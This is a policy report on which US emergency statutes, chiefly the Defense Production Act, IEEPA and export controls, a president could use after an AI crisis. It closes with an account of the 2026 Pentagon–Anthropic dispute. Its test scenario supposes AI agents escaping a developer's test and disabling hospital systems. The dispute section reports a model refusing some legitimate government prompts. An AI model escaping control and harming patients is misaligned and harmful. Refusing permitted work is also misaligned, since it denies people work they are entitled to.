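# Emergency Powers a US President Could Use After an AI Crisis

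## How US emergency powers work, and the three uses tested here

Emergency powers in United States law are authorities that a president may use in a crisis and that are dormant or much narrower at other times. Nearly all of them come from statutes passed by Congress, because the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Presidents have also claimed inherent powers to act in emergencies, but the Supreme Court has given little guidance on whether such powers exist or how far they go. Goitein directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. She is a fierce critic of President Trump's use of these laws, but her account of the framework is conventional.

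Congress wrote the most important of these statutes for wars, shortages and foreign threats, decades before large AI models existed. A president acting within hours of a serious AI incident would have to fit the incident to one of these statutes, because new legislation takes far longer. The most exposed companies would be frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train the most capable AI models.

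A declaration of national emergency gives the president only the powers that statutes attach to it, though people often take it for a grant of power in itself, and President Trump has sometimes spoken as if it were one. In 2025 he took command of the police in Washington, D.C., under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. As the deadline approached, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep control if Congress did not act. Goitein notes that none of the powers a declaration makes available concerns the city's police. Similarly, declaring a national emergency over runaway AI agents would not by itself let the president close data centres, which would still require a statute that covers them.

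### The declaration procedure

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for using emergency powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019), the Act abolished or changed some older grants of emergency authority and set formal requirements for using others. Under this procedure, President Trump signed an order on 26 August 2026 about foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid and the power stations that feed it. The Federal Register published it as *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026).

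Section 1621 of Title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President* (2018), authorises the president to declare a national emergency in order to use special powers that Acts of Congress grant during one. The statute does not define an emergency. Its second subsection, reproduced in FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 1621*, keeps those powers out of effect until the president "specifically declares" an emergency. In the grid order, the president found that the foreign supply of grid equipment was an unusual and extraordinary threat with its source largely abroad. Part of the president's reasoning was that the growth of data centres and artificial intelligence has made the country more dependent on electricity, so a successful attack on the grid would do more harm.

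Section 1631 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any emergency power until the president names the statutory provisions under which he or other officers will act. He can do so in the declaration or in later executive orders. A president could therefore declare an emergency on the first day of an AI crisis, name one statute, and add others as he learned what had happened. The grid order names the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions.

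The president must also send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Register's office received the grid order on 28 August and published it on 31 August. The order's prohibitions cover transactions begun after the date it was signed, so the wait for publication did not delay them.

The Act requires the executive branch to keep a record of significant orders issued under an emergency and to report the emergency's cost to Congress for each six-month period. In the grid order, the president assigned this duty to the Secretary of Energy.

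Under *50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*, an emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice and sends it to Congress within the 90 days before that date. In practice renewal is easy. The emergency that President George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is still in force, and Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* covers its latest extension. Congress can end an emergency sooner by a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

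A president could declare an emergency and name the foreign threat in an afternoon, and no outside body has to approve the evidence first. Carrying out an order can take much longer. The grid order forbids a transaction only if the Secretary of Energy has determined that it involves a suspect foreign supplier and poses an undue risk, and it gives the department 120 days to write rules. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) therefore warns readers against treating it as an immediate blanket ban. The rules are due by 24 December 2026, and in September the department was still asking industry how to define the key terms. This delay results from how the administration chose to draft the order. Other IEEPA orders have frozen named persons' assets on the day they were signed, and a president responding to an AI attack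 could do the same if he knew whom to name.

### How many powers a declaration opens

The Brennan Center, the usual source for a count, identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when a president declares a national emergency, and another 13 that require a declaration by Congress. Goitein was still using the figure of 137 in October 2025. The powers cover subjects from military deployment to agriculture. The ones she finds most open to abuse include powers to shut down or take over communications facilities, to freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval, and to control domestic transport.

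Most of the 137 provisions have no bearing on AI companies, so the total is a poor guide to what a president could do to one. It matters more that many of the provisions carry few conditions. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 with no meaningful restriction beyond the declaration itself, and adds that courts often treat a challenge to the declaration as a political question that they should not decide. After a declaration, a company resisting an order under one of those provisions would have little to argue about except the wording of the statute.

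Declarations have also become common. By Goitein's count, President Trump declared nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in President Biden's four years. Diamond and Goitein both think that few of the recent declarations responded to a real crisis. An AI disaster would look more like an emergency in the ordinary sense than most of the situations that prompted them.

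### Which laws need a declaration

Proposals for applying existing law to AI often start with the same few statutes. The Center for American Progress' chapter *The White House*, part of the think tank's longer study of what federal agencies could do about AI, lists IEEPA and the Defense Production Act (DPA) alongside conditions on federal grants and contracts. These laws differ in what must happen before a president can use them, which matters in the first days of a crisis.

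A president can use IEEPA only after declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act and also finding an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. He can then block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The grid order contains the required finding in nearly those words.

The DPA lets the president direct and finance private industry for national defense. He can use its main powers without declaring an emergency, so long as he or his officials make the findings that each part of the Act requires. For instance, he can put government contracts ahead of private ones when doing so promotes "the national defense", a phrase whose definition Congress has repeatedly widened. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* cites official guidance under which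 the president can use these powers to respond to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters.

A declaration can still loosen some of the DPA's limits. Diamond describes a waiver in the Act that removes limits on the president's authority to direct investment in domestic industry, on the sole condition that a national emergency exists. President Trump met that condition when he declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. Christine Wallace, an executive at Everstar, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025) that the same declaration could help AI data centres get power faster, and she listed the DPA among the tools it made available. She is right about the waiver, but the president could already use most of the Act without a declaration.

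Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to foreign places or persons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them as part of its everyday work. It keeps a list of more than 3,000 controlled items and a separate list of restricted companies and individuals, and it can add to either without an emergency. It can also notify a single company by letter that a particular transaction needs a licence. In a crisis, that may be the quickest of these tools because the system for using it is already in place.

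Some emergency laws fall outside the 1976 Act. The Insurrection Act lets the president deploy troops inside the country without declaring a national emergency, though Goitein rightly counts it as an emergency power.

A president's claim to power under a broad emergency law may also be weaker when an ordinary, specific statute normally governs the action. A legal scholar writing on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that courts presume against finding new powers in the emergency law in such cases. This is not settled law, but if courts adopted it, a president who used IEEPA to stop the export of an AI model would have to explain why export controls were not enough.

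In a memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, the Institute for Law & AI considered whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing advanced AI. Its short answer was "no", though parts of the memorandum are now out of date. But a president acting in a crisis may want much less than a licensing system. He may only want one company to stop one activity that same day, and existing statutes could be more useful for that.

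### Justice Jackson's three categories

Courts asked to judge such an order would probably start with Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from holding the nation's steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson explained how presidential power grows or shrinks depending on what Congress has done.

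The president's power is greatest when Congress has expressly or implicitly authorised his action, because he then has his own constitutional powers plus all those Congress can delegate. The Commerce Department has this authorisation when it refuses a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign military laboratory. A challenger would have to show that the refusal exceeds the statute or that the Constitution forbids it even when Congress and the president act together, for instance because it violates a protected right.

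Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president can rely only on his own authority. Jackson called this a twilight zone, in which the president and Congress may share power or it may be unclear who has it. Outcomes there depend heavily on events. If a president sent federal inspectors to observe a training run and no statute allowed or prohibited it, his lawyers would have to argue from the urgency of the danger and from Congress's silence, and it is hard to predict how a court would respond.

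A president's power is weakest when he acts against what Congress has expressly or implicitly decided. He then has only his own constitutional powers, minus any powers Congress has over the same subject. A president would be in this position if he kept a developer under government orders after a statutory time limit had expired. Goitein reads *Youngstown* to mean that a president may disregard a statute only if Congress exceeded its own authority in passing it.

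The Supreme Court later adopted this scheme, though it cautioned in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) that real cases fall along a spectrum. The scheme does not settle the hardest question, which is what a given statute authorises. A president will nearly always claim that some statute authorises him, so a court must first read the statute. President Biden pointed to an emergency law when he tried to cancel student debt, and President Trump pointed to IEEPA when he imposed worldwide tariffs. The Court held that neither law reached that far, ruling on the tariffs in February 2026. A dispute over an AI order would most likely depend on the same kind of reading. Jackson distrusted emergency powers with no statute behind them, and Diamond quotes his warning that such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

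### What an order could reach

An order about AI could apply to chips and data centres, the electricity that powers them, model weights, staff, products already released, or foreign customers.

Chips and data centres, together known as compute, are the easiest to find because they are large, expensive and tied to a place. The Institute for Law & AI records suggestions that the government use the DPA to get chips ahead of private buyers, or to obtain cloud computing in a crisis. For electricity, Wallace's article describes orders under the Federal Power Act that could compel a grid connection for facilities the government thinks critical. The grid order of August 2026 goes further by allowing the Secretary of Energy, once he has made the required findings, to have foreign equipment disconnected or removed even if it was in place before the order.

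Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require developers to report who owned and held the weights of certain powerful models and how they protected them. Such an order can bind the company, but it can't retrieve a stolen copy of the weights.

Export rules can also restrict a developer's staff. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a developer might need a licence before one of its own foreign engineers could look at controlled technology. Other rules require Americans to get a licence before supporting certain foreign weapons or chip projects, and "support" covers almost any service or employment that might help.

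How much the government can restrict a released product depends largely on how the developer released it. When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can switch it off if ordered to. But the export rules generally do not apply to published software that anyone may download and pass on. Foreign customers are easier to restrict, because the Commerce Department can put them on its restricted list, and a president can use IEEPA to block their dealings with Americans if he can make the foreign-threat finding.

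### Restraint, mobilisation and foreign punishment

A president might use these powers for three purposes. Restraint means using a power to slow, stop, inspect or license a US developer's work. Mobilisation means using one to take, direct or speed up AI capacity for the government. Foreign punishment means using one to penalise a foreign state, company or person. A single order can serve more than one purpose. For example, if the government claims a developer's next shipment of chips for its own work, it mobilises the chips and restrains the developer.

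This report tests each law against two hypothetical cases. In the domestic-accident case, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escape from a test at a US developer and disable hospital systems. No foreign government is involved. In the foreign-attack case, a foreign state steals the weights of a US model and uses the model to attack a US power grid. The table lists what a president might want to do in each case, without yet considering whether any law would allow it.

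| Use | Domestic-accident case | Foreign-attack case |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Halt the developer's tests and inspect its records | Make developers lock down their weights |
| Mobilisation | Put compute and engineers to work restoring the hospitals | Direct models, chips and power to defending the grid |
| Foreign punishment | No obvious target | Freeze the attackers' assets and cut off their supply of chips |

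IEEPA fits the foreign attack almost exactly, but its requirement of a foreign source is a serious obstacle in the domestic accident. The DPA could apply in either case if officials tied their orders to national defense. Export controls could also apply in either case, but they mainly cover what a developer sends abroad or shares with foreigners, so they would do little to help a hospital whose systems are down.

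In a real crisis, the president might not know at first which case he was in. To a hospital whose network was failing, AI agents that had escaped from a test could look much the same as a stolen model under foreign control. He could take some action under the DPA and export controls while investigators looked for the source, but to use IEEPA he would have to sign a finding about where the threat came from.

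## Putting government orders first: Title I of the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) would probably be the quickest legal way for a president to get computing capacity within a day or two of an AI disaster. It lets him make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. This is called a rated order because it carries a priority rating. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who gets them and for what use.

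Agencies issue rated orders constantly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client alert from the US law firm Haynes Boone. That is roughly 350,000 a year, most of them ordinary military purchases. The government has hardly used allocation since the Cold War. A president who wanted to mobilise AI capacity could mostly rely on rated orders, but restraining a developer would require allocation, for which there is far less past practice to follow.

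### In force until 11 December 2026

Title I is in force but will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. The DPA has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed provisions of it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Recent renewals have been short. Most of the Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended it to 30 September 2026.

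A stopgap funding act moved the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), published in mid-August, still gave the earlier date, although the Senate had already passed the stopgap act by then. The House agreed to it on 1 September, and it became law the next day, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). President Trump could therefore still use the DPA on 22 October, when he opened the way for federal finance for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). That use involved financial incentives and no rated orders.

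Congress could miss the new date too. In late October, The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed another short extension among the likely outcomes but also described a partial government shutdown as possible. The annual defense bill could include a renewal, as it did last time. The bill has passed the House, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debating it failed in July.

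During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. Haynes Boone points out that companies must still carry out earlier rated contracts, and that agencies can arguably place new rated orders under those that allow repeated orders. The Pentagon could then keep ordering computing capacity from a cloud company with which it already had such a contract, while a health agency without one would have to buy computing like any other customer.

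An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, covered the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed an order that relied on other statutes to keep military supplies moving. Those statutes serve the armed forces, so they would do little to help a hospital get supplies.

### What counts as national defense

An order under Title I generally has to promote "the national defense", which the DPA defines broadly. The term covers military and energy production, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling and space. It also covers emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means physical or cyber-based systems whose loss would debilitate national security, which here includes the economy and public health or safety.

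Congress added emergency preparedness to the Act's definition of national defense in the 1990s, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. The Congressional Research Service notes a Senate bill that would add housing. Presidents have used the Act for purposes as different as missile production and deliveries of baby formula. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that an "ever-expanding definition" lets presidents of both parties subsidise the industries they favour. He is right that the definition has expanded, but the subsidies he criticises fall under a different part of the Act.

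Both test cases fit the definition. In the domestic-accident case, getting the hospitals running again would count as restoring critical infrastructure. In the foreign-attack case, officials defending the power grid could also cite energy. In either case, officials would still have to connect each order to that purpose. This is easy when the order is for computers to rebuild a hospital network, and much harder when it is to stop someone else's training run.

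### How a rated order works

A crisis order would not normally need the president's signature, because President Obama delegated the Title I powers to several departments in Executive Order 13603 of 2012. The Energy Department handles energy, Health and Human Services handles health resources, and other departments handle food, transport and water. The Commerce Department handles everything else, including chips and cloud computing. Commerce lets the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, among others, put ratings on their own purchases.

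An agency can use a rating only for a programme that a senior official has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes this finding for military programmes and the Secretary of Energy for energy programmes. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes it for nearly everything else, which would include the hospitals. Many programmes already have a finding, so an order that fits one of them can go out the same day.

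The detailed rules are in a Commerce Department regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. A rated order must carry a rating of either DO or DX, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count), a signature, and a statement that the regulation applies. If a company could not otherwise deliver a rated order on time, it must put DO orders ahead of unrated work, and DX orders ahead of both. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can approve a programme for DX, and they keep it for a few top-priority programmes. An order to help hospitals would most likely be DO. A company that needs goods or services from its own suppliers to fill a rated order must pass the rating on to them.

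The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. That would be too slow in an AI crisis, but the regulation allows shorter deadlines for emergency preparedness. The deadline can be as short as six hours if a disaster has already happened, or 12 hours if one is imminent.

A company cannot refuse a rated order on the grounds that it has promised its capacity to unrated customers. It must reject a delivery date that it cannot meet, or one that would disrupt already accepted rated orders of equal or higher rank, but it must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply what was ordered. What an AI company "supplies" is open to argument, and the Pentagon's 2026 threat against Anthropic made this a practical question. A developer might say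 that it sells access to a model with safeguards and has never offered one without them.

Developers with their own data centres may have another ground for refusing an order. A company can refuse an order for something it makes or acquires only for its own use, if it has filled no outside orders for it in the past two years. A developer that has only ever used a data centre to train its own models could therefore refuse an order for raw computing time there. If it had rented out some of that capacity, it would have to accept orders up to the amount it had rented out. Commerce can still direct a company to accept an emergency order even when one of these optional grounds for refusal applies.

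Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, but the maximum fine under the DPA is only $10,000, which is trivial for a large cloud company. Executives would worry more about the possible year in prison, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Most companies have little reason to resist, because the Act protects them from claims by customers whose orders are delayed. Under Section 707, nobody is liable for damages or penalties resulting "directly or indirectly" from compliance with a DPA order. Haynes Boone notes that this section does not expire with the rest of the Act. McDonnell Douglas relied on it after putting military work first during the Vietnam War and delivering dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in 1976, holding that the Act protected the manufacturer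 even where officials had asked for priority informally.

Section 707 gives a company a defence but no right to reimbursement. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders tried to recover from the government what they had spent settling injury claims. The Supreme Court ruled against them. A cloud company that settled with a customer after a rated order would face the same problem.

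### A rated order for 50,000 chips

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 AI chips. It has committed 40,000 to a frontier developer for a training run, 20,000 to business customers, and 10,000 to the military under an earlier DO order. The other 30,000 are free. After the hospital accident, the Department of Homeland Security sends the provider a DO order to use 50,000 chips for 30 days.

The provider uses its 30,000 free chips first, since it has to disrupt other customers only as much as it needs to meet the delivery date. It still needs 20,000 more. It cannot take them from the military, whose earlier order has the same rank, so they must come from the developer and the business customers. The regulation does not rank unrated customers against each other, so the provider can choose whose chips to take.

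| Holder | Chips before | After, if the developer bears the whole loss | After, if unrated customers share it in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's training run | 40,000 | 20,000 | 26,667 |
| Business customers | 20,000 | 20,000 | 13,333 |
| Earlier military order (DO) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New rated order (DO) | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

A DX rating would make no difference here, because the provider can find enough chips without taking any from the military. It would matter if the department wanted 95,000 chips. A DO order could get the department 90,000 on time, and the provider would have to offer a later date for the other 5,000. A DX order would require the provider to take those 5,000 from the military.

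The government pays the normal price, because the regulation forbids a company to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or to set different terms. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, 50,000 chips for 30 days would cost $72 million. The provider would lose $28.8 million in revenue from the customers it displaced, but its total revenue would still rise by $43.2 million because 30,000 of the chips had been idle. The developer would get nothing from the government for the delay to its training run. If its contract allowed, it could stop paying for chips it didn't receive, but section 707 would probably defeat a claim for damages against the provider.

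The department also needs money it can lawfully spend on this. As Smith describes, the stopgap act that extended Title I generally bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. An agency with an existing budget for responding to cyberattacks could probably use that money. An agency setting up a new AI programme might have to go to Congress first.

### Ventilators and natural gas

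The best-known recent rated order went to General Motors in 2020. The company was already preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small manufacturer, when President Trump signed a memorandum on 27 March. In it, he directed the Department of Health and Human Services to require General Motors to accept federal contracts. On 8 April the department announced a $489.4 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, which General Motors delivered by the end of August.

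The DPA's contribution is hard to judge because the company had begun work before the president acted. Demand had also changed by the time the machines arrived. Around the end of August, the department cancelled the undelivered part of some other ventilator contracts because the national stockpile had enough ventilators.

A rated order for computing could produce results faster than that, because the chips already exist and the provider only has to reassign them. Getting more chips made would be slow. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and a US priority rating has no legal force there.

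During California's energy crisis, gas suppliers began refusing to sell to Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility with nearly four million gas customers, because they doubted it could pay. On 19 January 2001, his last full day in office, President Clinton invoked the DPA together with a natural gas statute, and the Energy Department ordered suppliers to keep selling. President George W. Bush extended the order for about two weeks, then let it expire. The gas kept flowing while the order lasted, but the utility went bankrupt in April.

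The California order relied on a DPA provision written for energy supplies, so it is an imperfect precedent for AI. But it shows the government using its priority power on behalf of a private buyer. In the foreign-attack case, officials could try something similar by requiring a cloud company to serve the grid operator directly, and the operator would pay.

### Allocation and the civilian market

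A rated order puts the government or an approved buyer ahead of a company's other customers. An allocation order lets officials decide how a company uses its capacity, even when they aren't buying anything. The Commerce regulation provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment limits how much of something may go to a particular use. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. For example, it can require the company to stop using certain facilities or switch them to another purpose.

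In the example above, Commerce could tell the cloud provider to reserve 20,000 chips for hospitals, or cap the number it supplies for training. The provider would then have less freedom to choose which customers' needs to leave unmet.

The president must make two more findings before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that defense needs can't otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Under the Commerce regulation, the Secretary of Commerce puts these findings in writing and the president has to approve them.

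The subsection that requires these findings applies to controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Officials do not make such findings for each of the hundreds of thousands of rated orders they place in a year. The government would therefore need them to ration AI chips across the whole country, but not to place the order for 50,000 chips. The Congressional Research Service describes the findings as a condition for using Title I at all, which is too broad.

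Cloud computing is harder to classify. The president can allocate "materials, services, and facilities", but the extra findings are required only for a "material". Government lawyers could argue that renting out computing time is a service, so the findings aren't required. A cloud company would answer that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use, and that time on a chip is such a service. A cautious administration would make the findings anyway, which shouldn't be difficult while advanced chips are in short supply.

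### Could allocation stop a training run?

If the president wanted the developer whose agents caused the accident to stop training its next model, he could have Commerce issue a directive forbidding cloud companies to supply chips for training runs above a certain size. The Act's wording gives some support for this, since he can allocate facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate to promote national defense, and a directive can prohibit a use.

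The government has also used allocation to stop private transactions before. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued a rule under Title I that blocked exports of certain masks, respirators and gloves without its approval. Customs officers held shipments while FEMA decided whether to keep the goods in the country or allow their export. An AI training run is also easier to interrupt than most uses of computing, because the developer can save its progress and resume weeks later.

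But FEMA stopped the masks from leaving because American hospitals needed them. A president who idled 40,000 chips for fear of what they might produce would not need the chips. His lawyers could reply that preventing another accident protects critical infrastructure, which is part of the Act's definition of national defense. That argument fits the Act's wording, but it would turn a law about supplies into a system for licensing AI training. The Supreme Court's rejection of the IEEPA tariffs suggests that a president would struggle to claim such a broad power under an old emergency statute.

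Commerce's own regulation would also be an obstacle. Under it, Commerce's policy is to allocate only when rated orders cannot meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged economic disruption, and to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An order aimed at one developer's training run fits that policy poorly. Commerce could rewrite the regulation, but a judge would see that it had done so with one company in mind.

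The president might try to get the same result with a rated order so large that it left no room for the training run. But the regulation forbids agencies to order more than they need, so he would have to show a real use for the computing. Pentagon officials reportedly discussed a related idea, diverting Nvidia's production to military work to put pressure on its board, though the Pentagon denied that the discussions took place. In November 2026, Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the law did not support tying the company up in government contracts and that export controls would be more effective, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

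Even an order that survived in court might not stop the developer. If it covered only one cloud company, the developer could rent chips from another or move the training run to its own data centre. An order about training also wouldn't switch off agents that had already escaped. Title I is more plausible as an indirect, temporary restraint. If the government took computing capacity that it really needed for the response, some training runs would slow down until it returned the chips.

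### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, which would extend the DPA to 30 September 2031. A bipartisan group of House members introduced it, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The bill as introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would delete "or appropriate" from the test for priorities and allocations, so the president would have to consider an order necessary for national defense. It would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still small for a cloud company.

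In addition to requiring the civilian-market findings, the bill would let the president control a civilian market only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. That control could last no more than a year and could be extended once, by up to 180 days, after a report to Congress.

The Congressional Research Service reads the emergency condition as a limit on all of Title I. But the limit seems narrower, because the bill puts the condition in the subsection on civilian markets. On that reading, agencies could still place ordinary rated orders without an emergency. Either way, the condition would be easy to meet, because a president can declare a national emergency so freely.

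Some of the bill's other changes would loosen Title I. Agencies could waive or revise "relevant regulations" to buy critical technologies faster under priority orders. If that phrase covers the Commerce regulation, an agency might try to shorten the six-hour deadline or drop some of the grounds for refusing an order. The bill would also widen the definition of national defense again, with more emphasis on public health. That would help officials justify an order after an attack on hospitals, though they could probably justify one already.

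In mid-August the bill still had no Senate companion. In June its supporters had also offered its Title I text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Representative Palmer of Alabama proposed a simpler amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would move the expiry date to 2031 without changing the powers.

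## Compulsion used as a threat: the Pentagon, Anthropic and Nvidia in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use them. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth did not carry out the threat. Instead, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have ruled on that label, but neither had to decide whether the DPA can force an AI developer to change its terms or its model.

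### The contract terms in dispute

Both sides accept most of the facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons would kill without human control.

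Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these two limits. Once it hands the finished model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors, it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or turn it off. If officers had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, Anthropic might never have found out.

During talks about a new deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every limit and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract, which left little room for an exception.

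Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been exchanging emails since December with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

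### From ultimatum to ban

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or the Pentagon might instead use the DPA to make the company provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and a DPA order would treat it as essential to national security.

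Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

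Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The president could act this quickly, without declaring an emergency or issuing a DPA order, because the government was Anthropic's customer.

### The supply-chain-risk laws

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters the next day, each invoking a different statute, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains.

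One letter relied on section 3252 of Title 10. Congress passed this law because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the military open to attacks on its systems. It lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. He must first consult procurement officials, then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also notify Congress.

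The other letter relied on section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That section defines supply-chain risk more broadly, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth determined that an urgent national security interest required him to act at once.

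| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of Defense |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a technology product |
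| Effect on other contractors | They cannot supply the product for sensitive national security systems | They cannot use the product in their Pentagon work |
| Latest ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Neither designation went as far as Hegseth's post. A company that makes military aircraft could still use Claude in its civilian business. The California court found nothing in section 3252 that would let the Secretary forbid all dealings with Anthropic or bar it from supplying other agencies.

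### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's best argument is that it cannot build military operations around a product if the supplier decides which lawful tasks it will perform. Anthropic's training determines what Claude refuses to do, and the Pentagon cannot inspect the model well enough to predict every refusal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners worked on a fix. Michael also said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Commanders can't plan an attack that depends on the company answering and agreeing.

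There is also a democratic argument that, because voters choose the president and Congress writes the law, a private company should not add its own rules about which lawful operations may go ahead. Joel Thayer (2026) makes a version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the president. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

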